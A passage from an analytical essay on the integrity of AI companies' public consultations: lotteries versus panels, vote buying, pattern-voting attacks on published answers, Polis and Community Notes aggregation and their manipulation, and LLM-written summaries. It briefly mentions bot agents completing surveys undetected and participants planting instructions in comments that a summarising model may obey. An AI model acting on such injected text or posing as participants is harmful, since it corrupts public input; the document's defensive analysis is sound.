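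The project did only a cursory audit and knew of no independent one, though it published the data an auditor would need. It blamed the low turnout on confusion about who could vote, poor publicity and a feeling that the answers were obvious. Between 30 and 40 people voted only after a staff member talked to them. With 20 to 26 votes on each question, none of the results met the one-in-a-million standard. More votes could not have fixed the more basic problem that voters may have differed from non-voters.

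### Lotteries and survey panels

Anthropic and OpenAI did not choose their participants by lottery. Collective Constitutional AI used a quota sample from a commercial panel of people who had signed up to take surveys. Such a sample resembles the population on the chosen characteristics, but most Americans had no chance of taking part because they had never joined a panel, and nobody knows what chance the rest had.

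A citizens' assembly with a 3% response rate also consists of volunteers, and people who give up several weekends to discuss policy are unusual. A 20-minute survey may attract a wider range of people. On representativeness alone, the case for a lottery is weaker than its supporters often suggest, especially if the organiser pays nothing and asks for a lot of time.

The difference is much larger for security. Anyone can apply to join a survey panel, so a person with 50 false accounts can wait for a survey about AI, but those accounts won't help them get invitations that are sent to randomly chosen addresses.

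Outsiders can also check a lottery, but they can't check a panel in the same way because survey companies treat their membership lists and selection methods as trade secrets. Chaum complains that pollsters often correct their samples with unpublished models, which may introduce new bias. A public draw from a panel's membership list would stop a company from redrawing until it liked the sample, but it would not remove false members already on the list.

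The main obstacle to a lottery is finding a list to draw from. Many countries have an electoral roll or a postal address file, but no single register covers all 19 countries in OpenAI's study. Where no good list exists, Chaum suggests choosing areas at random, selecting homes within them from satellite images, and sending staff to collect the votes. He estimates that a worldwide vote with a sample of about 1,000 might cost as little as $10 million, or roughly $10,000 per vote.

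## Applying ballot secrecy to discussion and written statements

Choosing a panel by lottery keeps a buyer from filling it in advance, but the buyer can still approach its members after the draw. Elections deal with this by making votes receipt-free, which means voters cannot prove to a buyer how they voted. Whether a public input process should do the same is less obvious, because participants answer dozens of questions, write their own statements and sometimes discuss them with each other.

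The argument that it should be receipt-free has four premises:

1. The outcome is worth buying.
2. A buyer can find participants.
3. Participants can prove to the buyer what they did.
4. Secrecy can remove that proof without harming the process.

The argument needs all four. If nobody wants to buy the outcome, for example, the organiser has no reason to hide anything from a buyer.

### Is an advisory survey worth buying?

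One view is that nobody has a reason to pay participants in a small advisory survey, let alone threaten them. An election puts someone in office, but a company that surveys people about chatbots could ignore their answers, even if someone had paid 50 of the participants.

But answers are so cheap to buy that a buyer doesn't need much confidence that they will have an effect. Suppose a buyer pays 50 people $100 each, and there is a one in 20 chance that their answers change the model specification. The $5,000 is well spent if the change is worth more than $100,000 to the buyer. A government or a large company might easily value how a chatbot describes it at more than that. Broadband companies funded millions of comments on net neutrality in 2017, although the regulator did not have to follow them.

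The stakes could also rise. Konya and colleagues want to create a public record of what people everywhere want for the future, which they call a "will of humanity" signal, and to align the most powerful AI systems with it. Some company consultations are already larger than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists the events held on a video discussion platform built at Stanford University. At one, held for Meta in December 2022, 7,863 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. At another, in October 2023, 1,602 people from four countries discussed generative AI.

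The objection is stronger against threats than against payments, because threatening people is a crime almost everywhere and few buyers have any hold over strangers on a survey panel. But some people need secrecy even if the outcome is worth nothing. A government that punishes dissent may object to a citizen telling an American company that its chatbot should criticise the government more freely, whether or not the survey changes the chatbot.

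### Finding someone to pay

Collective Constitutional AI had 1,002 participants from a population of about 260 million US adults, so an advertisement offering to buy answers, shown to a million adults at random, would have reached about four of them. Using an AI agent that evades detection is cheaper than bribery, at about $6 per completed survey, and involves no participant who could report the offer. There is no known case of bought answers in an AI company's consultation.

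However, participants can look for buyers. Members of paid panels already trade accounts on Facebook, so an offer posted there would reach far more participants than a general advertisement. False accounts are a cheap alternative only if organisers fail to keep them out. If an organiser invites people by post and checks that they exist, paying real participants may be the only way left to manipulate the input.

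Discussion makes participants much easier to find, because they meet each other. On the Stanford platform, 8 to 15 people usually share a room and see each other on video. If the organiser regroups participants between sessions, someone who attends four sessions in rooms of 12 could meet up to 44 others.

Every offer puts the buyer at risk of being reported, though. If one person in 20 would report an offer, the chance that 50 offers all go unreported is about 8%. That risk is a deterrent, but it depends on participants knowing whom to tell and on the organiser wanting to hear about it.

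### How a set of answers becomes a signature

Published results can reveal how someone voted even if the voting software gives participants no receipt. In the Italian attack, also called pattern voting, a coercer tells each voter to fill in a long ballot in a different way. When officials publish the individual ballots, the coercer looks for each pattern and learns who disobeyed. The attack works when there are far more possible ballots than voters. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) traces the name to a practice once common in Sicily.

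Elections in which voters rank many candidates are especially vulnerable to coercion. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) describes a coercer who tells a voter to rank the coercer's favourite first, followed by unpopular candidates in an unusual order that identifies the voter. The coercer does not need a public release if they can see the ballots as a volunteer at the count.

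A survey can have far more possible answer sets than a ranked ballot. Thirty statements with three options each allow 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, answer patterns. Far fewer than 30 statements are enough to identify someone. Suppose that on each of five statements only 10% of people give a certain answer, and that their answers are independent. Only about one person in 100,000 would give all five unusual answers, so the chance that anyone in a panel of 1,000 does so by accident is about 1%. The real chance is higher because people who reject one popular statement often reject others, but using a few more statements would offset this.

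Participants in Collective Constitutional AI saw different selections of statements, which made it harder for a participant and a vote buyer to agree on a voting pattern in advance. But the participant could have given the buyer a list of their statements and votes before the data came out, and few other records would have matched it.

Written answers can identify people even more easily. Five words chosen freely from a list of 1,000 can form 10¹⁵ sequences, nearly five times the number of patterns in the survey. If the published data connect a comment to its author's votes, a phrase agreed on in advance can identify all of that person's votes and comments. A comment can also identify its author by accident, for instance by mentioning a job and a small town.

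Hiding the data may seem pointless when someone answering at home can film the screen. *vVote* (2014), which describes a verifiable voting system for the Australian state of Victoria, uses similar reasoning. It does not try to defend against Italian attacks, or against coercion that was harder to carry out and no more effective, because the state's paper ballots already allowed Italian attacks.

However, a video is weaker evidence than a published record. A participant can film a fake copy of the survey page, or change their answers after filming if the organiser allows it, while the published record shows which answers the organiser finally counted. A buyer can also check hundreds of records with a simple program. But if participants cannot change their answers, or someone watches them until the deadline, hiding the records will achieve little.

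### What published ballots revealed in Maricopa County

*Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) measured how many people's votes would become known if officials published every ballot from the 2020 general election in Maricopa County, Arizona. About 2.1 million people voted in that election, in up to roughly 60 contests.

The ballots had no names on them, but each ballot record showed the voter's precinct, the contests they could vote in, and whether they voted by mail, in person or on a provisional ballot. Public records listed the same details beside each voter's name. If everyone who shared those details chose the same candidate, anyone could look up their names and know how they had voted.

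| What the county publishes | Voters with at least one vote exposed | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each precinct | 19 | 0.0009% |
| Totals for each precinct and voting method, its usual practice | 1,088 | 0.05% |
| Every ballot | 3,492 | 0.17% |

Most of the risk fell on a few voters. Provisional ballots and ballots limited to federal offices made up 0.6% of all ballots but 86% of the ballots with an exposed vote. Their votes were more often exposed because so few people in any precinct used these ballots.

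The size of the group matters because small groups are more likely to be unanimous. If each of N people independently picks option h with probability w_h, the expected number of exposed votes is

N × (w₁^N + w₂^N + …).

When 70% of people prefer one of two options, unanimous results expose an average of 0.85 votes in a group of five but less than 0.01 in a group of 22. OpenAI's study had an average of about 37 participants per country outside the United States. If 90% of people agree with a statement, there is a 2% chance that all 37 do. With 30 such statements, the chance of at least one unanimous result is about 46%. Survey participants are protected because no public file lists them, but people in a discussion may know each other's names.

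These figures are reassuring about accidental exposure but are almost no help in judging the risk of vote selling. Kuriwaki and colleagues deliberately left out voters who want to prove how they voted, partly because vote buying is already a federal crime in the United States. That law doesn't cover a company's survey. The researchers also point out that complete rankings of candidates are nearly always unique. Publishing such ballots, or the full records of a long survey, could therefore give nearly everyone a way to prove how they voted or answered, even if it exposed hardly anyone against their will.

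Kuriwaki and colleagues also explain why full ballot records help a vote buyer more than totals do. Suppose a buyer pays one person to vote for Trump and yes on a referendum, and another to vote for Biden and no. If one instead votes for Trump and no and the other for Biden and yes, the totals still match what the buyer paid for, but the buyer could see from the individual ballots that both broke the deal.

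### What hiding the pattern costs auditors

Every way of hiding these patterns also removes something that outsiders could use to check the result.

| What the organiser does | Effect on a buyer | Cost to auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Asks fewer questions | With five questions there are only 243 patterns, so many people share one | They learn less about each person |
| Publishes answers to each question separately | Combinations of answers disappear | They can check totals but not opinion groups |
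| Publishes only verified totals | There are no individual records to search | They cannot look for suspicious records or try other ways of counting |
| Merges or hides small groups | Rare records are harder to single out | They cannot check results for those groups |
| Delays publication | The buyer has to wait for proof | They may find errors only after the company has trained a model |
| Shows full records to a few auditors | The buyer sees nothing unless an auditor leaks it | Everyone else has to trust those auditors |

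Separating the answers is the obvious choice for ordinary ballots. Bernhard and colleagues say that this easily defeats the Italian attack when officials can count each contest on its own, but that the attack is much harder to defeat when a ranking has to stay together. Some US voting systems already produce records that do not connect the pages of a long ballot.

Collective Constitutional AI is one of the harder cases because its result depended on opinion groups. Huang and colleagues multiplied the share of one group that agreed with a statement by the share of the other group that did, and the cut-off for the constitution was 0.723. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included, while one with 100% support in one group and 70% in the other scores 0.70 and is excluded. If the groups are the same size, auditors with only the overall figures would see 86% and 85%,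 and could not tell why only the first statement became a principle.

Kuriwaki and colleagues calculate that in Maricopa County, hiding details for groups of five or fewer voters would prevent 65% of vote exposures. Preventing all of them would require hiding details for groups of up to 31, which would affect more than 11,000 ballots that were never at risk. North Carolina instead adds secret random numbers to some published results, and warns that the candidate who appears to have won may not be the actual winner. A survey that did this would have the same problem with any statement close to the cut-off.

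Cryptography can verify totals without releasing the ballots. *STAR-Vote* (2012), a design that combines paper and encrypted ballots, includes an audit meant to do this and prevent pattern voting. But Bernhard and colleagues list complex ballots as an open problem, because nobody had found a way to compare each ballot's paper and electronic versions without exposing voters to the Italian attack. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) warns that counting such ballots in encrypted form can take a lot of computing power and may still leak information.

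*Risk-Limiting Tallies* proposes opening only a random sample of the ballots. Voters who disobeyed a coercer can then say the sample did not include their ballot. This works better against threats than against bribes. If the organiser opened one record in five, a buyer could offer five times the usual price to people whose pattern appeared in the sample, and an obedient seller would earn the same on average as before.

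### Should people answer for their reasons?

The case against secrecy is that people who influence others should have to explain themselves. In 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a vote is a trust, that people should normally vote in public, and that a secret ballot encourages them to think only of their own interests. His argument is somewhat persuasive here because a panel of 1,000 could affect what a chatbot tells millions of people who had no say. A named participant can also answer questions about an unclear comment.

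According to Gelauff and colleagues, a 2015 review by Dennis Friess and Christiane Eilders concluded that identifying people makes online discussion more rational and civil but may reduce participation and exclude some people. Much of the research on online discussion covers social media and other open websites, so it is unclear how far it applies to an invited panel.

Supporters of secrecy disagree about what it is for. Bernhard and colleagues treat it as a means of getting the right outcome, since an election may produce the wrong one if people do not express what they really want. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, use the secret ballot as an example of a rule that takes priority over accuracy. They point out that people consider it essential even though nobody can audit an individual's vote, which makes some things harder to measure.

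Secrecy should apply to every topic if it is a condition of a fair vote, but if it is only a means to honest answers, an organiser could reasonably drop it for a question about tone or format, where few people have anything to fear. The second view seems more convincing for a public input process, since its purpose is to find out what people think and why. But the organiser is a poor judge of which topics are harmless. A question about how a chatbot should discuss marriage may seem mild to the company and dangerous to someone whose family reads their answers.

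A common compromise is to discuss the question openly and then vote in secret. Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s, works much like this. A representative sample reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. Participants complete a survey before and after, so researchers can see how their opinions changed. Nobody has to reach a consensus, and moderators do not ask for a show of hands. Participants must explain their views to the group but do not have to reveal their final decision.

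### What Stanford's platform records

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform moved this method online. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025. Software, rather than a human moderator, manages a queue of speakers, gives each one 45 seconds by default and encourages quiet participants to speak.

Gelauff and colleagues report that the platform keeps audio of each turn and a transcript that identifies the speaker. It also records when people join and leave, what browser and device they use and, since November 2025, when they turn their cameras on or off. Since 2021 it has saved partly written questions. Supervisors can watch a room without being seen by participants and can read the transcript during the discussion.

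Votes have more protection. Polls inside the room are anonymous and limited to matters of process, such as whether to move on to the next topic. The organiser collects opinions on the issue in separate surveys. However, researchers can connect people's survey answers to what they said in the discussion. A study by Young Jee Kim, cited by Gelauff and colleagues, did this to see whether more advantaged people dominate the discussion. The final survey can therefore be secret from the other people in the room but not from the organiser. If the organiser published the discussion and survey data with the same identifiers, a person's voice or story could reveal their vote.

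No form of encryption can hide a spoken argument from its intended audience. A buyer who pays someone to make a particular point can check that they made it by sending a friend to the room or reading the transcript. A coercer who orders someone to stay away can ask other participants whether that person came. Keeler and Smyth note that coercion is hard to prevent by technical means alone because it can take place outside the voting system.

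The secret vote still limits the damage from paid speech. A paid speaker can vote against the argument they were paid to make, and everyone else can reject it without saying so. The buyer can try to persuade people, much as an advertiser does, but is not guaranteed any votes.

The argument for receipt-freeness therefore holds for the final vote but not for the discussion or the written reasons. That matters less if the organiser uses those reasons only as arguments, because a good point about how chatbots should handle medical questions is still good if someone paid for it. A vote, however, is supposed to express the voter's own view. Paid-for reasons become a problem again if the organiser counts how often people give a reason and treats that number as evidence of public opinion.

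Organisers can also hide an author's exact words by rewriting them. The moderators of Collective Constitutional AI changed "Never sexually harass" to a full sentence about what the AI should never do. They did this to make statements usable, but rewording can also remove a phrase that a buyer is looking for. Auditors who see only the new version cannot check whether it keeps the original meaning. Summaries written by language models have the same drawback.

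### A record of the arguments a person was shown

When thousands of people submit arguments, nobody can read them all, so whoever chooses which ones people see has a lot of influence over the vote. Syed and colleagues propose choosing arguments by a published rule that participants can check for themselves.

Voters can cite the argument that convinced them. In the paper's example, a local vote on night buses, each argument's score is the number of voters who have cited it, plus half the citations of every argument it supports or rebuts. An argument that the buses would reduce drink-driving has 31 citations and rebuts an objection about noise that has nine, so its score is 31 + 4.5 = 35.5. Each voter sees the highest-scoring arguments on both sides and can change how much weight the scoring rule gives to links between arguments, for example to see more rebuttals.

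Participants may also publish a signed record of the arguments they were shown, which Syed and colleagues call a "personally held receipt". Unlike a receipt for a vote, it shows only what the system did. Someone who saw ten arguments for the buses and ten against could have voted either way, so the record does not prove to a vote buyer how they voted. It does let the participant show that the organiser left out an argument the rule required.

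The record can still reveal something about the voter. To check it, an outsider needs to know the voter's settings, which may suggest what their opinions are. The available arguments also change as people submit new ones, so the list of arguments shows roughly when the voter opened the poll. If the organiser also published the time of each vote, that could be enough to work out how someone in a small panel voted.

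Syed and colleagues tested the rule only on simulated voters. In their main setup, 1,000 voters each saw up to 20 arguments per side, which covered an average of 81% of the different reasons on each side by the end of the poll. A method that took into account what each argument was about reached 84%. When a quarter of the simulated voters flooded the poll with arguments that made the same points, coverage fell by roughly half, even with a version of the rule designed to resist this. Records from real participants could help outsiders notice such flooding but would not prevent it.

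Syed and colleagues intend their rule for DirectDemocracyP2P, a platform that does not keep votes secret. Each vote is a signed message that names the argument the voter cited, so a vote buyer can read the vote directly. An organiser who wanted both protections would have to combine the record of arguments with a separate secret ballot and avoid publishing which argument each person cited.

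## Checking how answers are combined

An organiser may combine people's answers by a different rule from the one it announced, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the calculation to check. Even if the calculation is public and correct, participants may be able to steer the result with answers that look ordinary. Encrypted counting proves that a simple total is right, but it does not stop tactical voting. Public input processes also tend to go beyond adding up votes by sorting participants into groups, comparing the groups, or asking a language model to write up the result.

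### How Polis measures agreement between groups

Polis, the platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, does more than rank statements by how many people agree with them. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021), the software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, entering 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. If a participant has not seen a statement, the software fills in the average vote for that statement. In Collective Constitutional AI, averages would have filled roughly six-sevenths of the table.

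The software then gives each person a position on a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. Someone who has cast few votes lands near the centre because most of their row consists of averages, so the software moves them outwards. For a person who has voted on 38 of 275 statements, it multiplies the distance from the centre by √(275/38), or about 2.7. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes.

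Next, the software sorts people who are close together on the map into groups. It tries every number of groups from two to five and keeps the number that separates them best. For each group it estimates the share of members who agree with a statement as

P = (1 + A) ÷ (2 + N),

where N is the number of members who voted on the statement and A is the number who agreed. The extra 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. N includes people who passed, so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does.

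A statement's group-aware consensus is the product of the estimates for all the groups. Collective Constitutional AI's cut-off for this score was 0.723. If 96% of one group and 75% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.96 × 0.75 = 0.72 and is excluded. A statement with 85.5% support in both groups has the same average support but scores 0.731 and is included.

If the average is m and each group differs from it by d, the score is

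(m + d)(m − d) = m² − d²,

so the penalty for disagreement between groups is d². Here d is 0.105 and the penalty is 0.011, just enough to exclude the first statement.

With this cut-off, a group of any size could block a statement that less than 72.3% of its members supported, even if everyone in the other group wanted it. Small and colleagues intend this to protect minorities from the majority. Under this rule, Huang and colleagues dropped a statement that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, because neither had support in both groups.

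The protection covers only minorities that the software identifies as a group. Suppose 8% of the people in each of two groups use screen readers and object to a statement that everyone else likes. The statement still passes easily, with a score of 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.85. The screen reader users share a need, but if they vote like everyone else on most other subjects, they will be spread across the map and the software won't identify them as a group.

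### Why the groups matter

Dividing voters into groups differently can reverse the order of two statements even if nobody changes a vote. In this example, the software might treat B1 and B2 as one group or as two groups of equal size.

| | Agreement in A | Agreement in B1 | Agreement in B2 | Score with two groups | Score with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.740 | 0.636 |
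| Statement Y | 87% | 100% | 72% | 0.748 | 0.626 |

Y ranks first when there are two groups, but X ranks first when there are three. If the constitution had room for only one of them, which one was included would depend on the number of groups.

Outsiders often cannot check the number of groups Polis reports. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) collected the published data from 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the number of groups in the 112 where this was possible. The recalculated number differed from the reported one in 42 conversations and was higher in 33 of those. Polis updates its groups while votes are coming in, and each calculation starts from the result of the one before. The published files contain only the final state, so nobody can retrace the earlier calculations. Gelauff argues that the reported groups are partly an accident of this sequence of calculations,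 but does not claim that the recalculated groups are better.

Gelauff did not test Collective Constitutional AI's own calculation. The published code and votes give outsiders more material for checking it than an ordinary Polis export does.

Open code has also allowed people to find bugs that made Polis depart from its intended rules. The platform is supposed to show statements more often if they are new, if people tend to agree with them, or if they help to place participants on the map. Gelauff found that a bug had given all statements equal chances of being shown from March 2025 to July 2026. Small and colleagues reported an earlier bug that counted statements removed by moderators as if people had voted on them, which weakened the correction for people with few votes. A participant looking at the final map could not have noticed either bug, though neither was an attack.

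When the display rule works as intended, early votes strongly affect which statements people see. Under the formula Gelauff gives, if five people have agreed with one statement and five have passed on another equally divisive one, the software is 1,296 times as likely to show the first one next. A good but confusingly worded statement may therefore stop being shown before many people have seen it.

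Auditors might avoid some of these problems by testing the finished groups instead of retracing how the software reached them. *Check, Please* (2026) examines whether someone can efficiently certify that the output of a standard grouping method represents large sets of similar people in proportion to their numbers. Such a certificate would limit how unfair the outcome could be, even though it would not show that the organiser had followed its announced method.

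### Voting for effect

Suppose nine people are choosing a rule for when a chatbot may give political opinions. Four want "never", three want "only when asked", and two want "always", with "only when asked" as their second choice. If everyone votes honestly and the option with the most votes wins, "never" wins. The two people who want "always" can get their second choice by voting for "only when asked", which then wins by five votes to four.

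Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that this problem is almost unavoidable. Their theorem covers any voting rule that picks one winner from three or more possible outcomes, lets people rank them in any order, and does not use chance. Unless one person dictates the result, somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want.

The theorem does not always apply to separate yes-or-no votes. Suppose every statement with 60% support passes, and votes on one statement do not affect another. A person who wants a statement to pass then has no reason to do anything but agree with it, provided their opinion of it does not depend on which other statements pass.

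In Collective Constitutional AI, by contrast, the limit of 95 ideas made statements compete, so a participant could help a favourite by disagreeing with a rival they also liked. With about 70 votes from each group, changing one vote from agree to disagree would lower a statement's score by roughly 0.012, more than the gap between the two statements in the example at the cut-off.

The software also used votes to form the groups. If 25 people voted alike, and unlike everyone else, it might treat them as a separate group. If all 25 then opposed a statement, the estimated agreement in their group would be 1 in 27, and the statement's score could not exceed 0.04 however popular it was elsewhere. The published votes would not show whether these were false accounts, a campaign, or people with unusual views, whom the rule is meant to protect.

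There is no evidence that anyone voted tactically in Collective Constitutional AI. Doing so would have been difficult because participants did not know where the cut-off would fall, and most saw only a small share of the statements. A well-informed group that could see the results as they developed would have had a much better chance of succeeding.

Similar problems arise when developers train models directly on people's feedback. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing training methods give people an incentive to misreport their preferences. In the worst case, one person who misreports can move a model arbitrarily far from what would be best for the group.

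A person can pull a simple average toward their preferred answer by exaggerating. Suppose five people want a chatbot's medical warnings to be 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 sentences long. The average is 5. If the person who wants 8 claims to want 23, the average rises to 8, their preferred length. The median, the middle answer, stays at 5. The theorem doesn't apply to medians when each person has one ideal point on a line and likes options less the further they are from it.

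Buening and colleagues propose a training method based on medians that nearly removes the incentive to lie. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that fully removes this incentive performs k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of people giving feedback. These are mathematical limits, and real participants usually know too little about the training to manipulate it. But if a developer published its full method so that outsiders could check it, participants would also learn how their answers affected the model.

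### What outsiders found in Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is the largest test of what outsiders can do when an organiser publishes both its code and its data. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This aim is much like that of group-aware consensus, although Community Notes does not set an AI model's values.

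The software predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

In this formula, μ is the overall average, i_u is how generously the user rates, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people of all views. f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a single scale of opinion, so their product is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The software estimates all these values from the ratings. In the basic version of the rule, X publishes a note if i_n is above 0.4 and f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

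For example, suppose μ + i_u is 0.2 for everyone, and users sit at either 0.8 or −0.8 on the line. A partisan note with i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 0.5 gets a predicted rating of 0.9 from its own side and 0.1 from the other. A neutral note with i_n = 0.5 and f_n = 0 gets 0.7 from both. If nearly all the partisan note's ratings came from its own side, it would have a higher average rating than the neutral note, but only the neutral note would pass.

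Outsiders have been able to check X's decisions closely. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) rebuilt the basic model from the public data, which by June 2026 contained more than 200 million usable ratings. In an earlier version of the calculation, when a note X had published was compared with one it had rejected, the published note scored higher 99.3% of the time. X's full system has additional models and filters, so this result does not confirm every decision, but it would be hard to explain if X chose notes by some other rule.

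Public code also lets researchers test how different raters would have changed the results. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) ran X's software without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of 152,565 published notes, 4,587 (3%) lost that status. The most active raters were also more partisan than the rest. The experiment probably overstates how fragile the live system is, because X normally stops rescoring notes after two weeks and the researchers had to switch that limit off. Losing honest volunteers is also different from an attack, but the result shows how much a few people can matter even in a system this large.

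In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested attacks by running the system's public code on simulated ratings. When about 20% of raters worked together to suppress helpful notes from one side, the system published almost none of those notes and treated the other side's notes much as before. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could be enough. X's software is designed to remove unreliable raters by checking how often their ratings match the final decisions. Once there are enough dishonest raters to change those decisions, their ratings match too, and the filter stops working.

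A secret campaign involving a fifth of X's raters is unlikely because it would take more than 200,000 people. In a panel of 1,000, a fifth is 200 people and 5% is 50. The percentages would not carry over exactly to a different rule, but a small panel cannot rely on size for protection as X can.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reran the algorithm on real ratings, leaving certain ones out, and found that negative ratings from a small group with opposing views help make notes disappear after X has displayed them. These people may be acting together or may each dislike the note, and the ratings alone don't show which.

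To encourage reliable rating, X began scoring people on whether their ratings matched the eventual outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) argues that rewarding agreement in this way puts pressure on people with minority views to rate as the majority does. It used the public data to reconstruct raters' positions week by week, before and after the scoring began. If the paper is right, an organiser that paid survey participants for answers judged "reliable" in the same way could expect the same problem.

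Andreou and Sirivianos found a more basic limitation in X's model, which places everyone on one line that mostly follows left and right in politics. The ratings also reveal a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the rejected notes may have been worse. But a one-line model cannot detect when people with the same politics but opposite views of, say, public health agencies agree on a note. Whoever sets the number of dimensions or groups therefore decides which disagreements a statement has to bridge.

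### When a language model writes the result

Polis and Community Notes select from texts that people have written. A language model can instead read everyone's comments and write a new statement for the group.

The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Participants write down their opinions, and one model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a standard voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it in response. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports that more than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations, that over 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided afterwards.

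The Habermas Machine's voting rule is easy to check, but it counts predicted preferences. An outsider could confirm that the winning statement had the best predicted rankings without learning whether the predictions were right. Participants can reject the final statement, which is a safeguard, but they do not see most of the losing drafts.

Generative social choice, which Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims for representation instead of consensus. Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, 20 each. The method looks for a statement that a group of 20 would like as much as possible, assigns it to them, and repeats this with the remaining people. For any rating, such as "good", it guarantees that no 20 people would all give a statement left off the list that rating or better while all rating their own statement lower.

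Fish and colleagues prove this guarantee for a model that always finds the best statement and predicts people's ratings perfectly. Real models only approximate that, so the guarantee has to be tested for them. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 people said that the five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. The trial did not rule out a better statement, because nobody can ask people to rate every sentence that a model might have written.

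Consensus and representation can conflict. A view held by 20 of 100 people can be given one of the five statements even if the other 80 reject it, while group-aware consensus might exclude it. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) therefore measures the two separately, along with how much of the range of opinion a selection covers and how often its statements repeat each other. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which participants felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by one from Polis. But a model specification has to give one model usable instructions, so faithful but contradictory statements would leave the hardest decisions to whoever writes the final text.

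Ordinary AI summaries carry neither guarantee. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) support using AI in public discussion but acknowledge, citing several studies, that its summaries often under-represent minority views. In one of those studies, Olubusayo Olabisi and Ameeta Agrawal (2024) had models summarise tweets from three American language communities and varied which community's tweets came first. The summaries were equally well written whatever the order, but the order significantly affected how fairly they represented the three communities. An organiser could therefore change whose views appear in a summary just by reordering the comments.

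Outsiders would need the exact model, instructions, settings and order of the comments to repeat such a summary. Many commercial models can give different answers to the same request or become unavailable when the company replaces them. Participants can also try to influence the summary by writing comments that the model may treat as instructions, a risk that counting agree and disagree votes avoids.

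Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of an AI-written statement to the comments that led to it. The system would remove a comment, write the statement again and check whether the clause changed. Participants could then challenge specific clauses that misrepresented them. Zaghouani has not tested this design. If 50 people had made the same point, removing any one comment might change nothing, even though the 50 comments together led to the clause.

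### Published rules against written synthesis

In *Rules Before Oracles*, Syed and colleagues argue that even excellent results cannot make up for a process that people cannot reconstruct. They do not dispute that the Habermas Machine's statements found more common ground than those of human mediators, but they consider it unsuitable for binding decisions, just as an accurate vote count would be if nobody could audit it. Someone who suspects an opaque system of suppressing their side cannot check whether it is.

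Their own rule scores arguments by citations and links, so it ignores who wrote an argument and does not interpret its text. The same input always gives the same output, so participants can contest a result by repeating the calculation. They also object that participants have to trust the operator for the grouping step in Polis, and Gelauff's results support this objection.

In the simulations, the inspectable rule covered almost as many reasons as the best possible selection. But when every simulated author gave a proper reason, it covered no more reasons than picking arguments at random. It had a clear advantage only when some submissions contained no reasons or when the order of the arguments mattered. The simulations support the claim that inspectable rules need not be much worse, but they provide little evidence about how real people would use them.

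The main argument for written synthesis is scale. Enríquez and colleagues point out that deliberation with trained facilitators rarely extends beyond a few hundred people, while a model can summarise thousands of comments at little extra cost. A model can also translate and help people express views they struggle to put into words. Enríquez and colleagues do not want models to make the decisions, and advise keeping them separate from formal decision-making.

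A model can also write a compromise that nobody submitted, which a selection rule cannot do. When the groups in Collective Constitutional AI split over individual liberty and the common good, the rule could only discard both statements. A model might have drafted a version that both groups accepted, such as one that distinguished risks to the user from risks to other people.

Syed and colleagues' argument is strongest where the result binds someone. A summary that only helps staff understand thousands of comments does not need the same standard of proof as an election. But if a company presents a summary as what the public wants, or trains a model on it, readers need a way to check it. Checking is especially important if the company's own model wrote the summary, since that model may already be biased towards the company's existing text.

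Some proposals combine the two approaches by having a model write drafts and people vote on them. Zaghouani would require participants' approval for the final text and let them veto it. Nudo and colleagues cite research on Community Notes suggesting that AI-written notes win agreement across political lines when a consensus rule chooses among them. Outsiders can check such a vote like any other, but it is harder for them to check why the model offered those drafts. If none of the drafts includes a group's view, that group can only vote no.

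## What the organiser decides before and after the vote

Even if every participant in an AI company's public vote is a real person, nobody sells an answer, and outsiders confirm the count, the company may be wrong to claim that its model reflects the public's values. It may have left awkward subjects out of the questions. Its staff may have changed the meaning of the answers while turning them into a specification, and its managers may have rejected results they disliked. The model may also not follow the specification.

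### Choosing what people can disagree about

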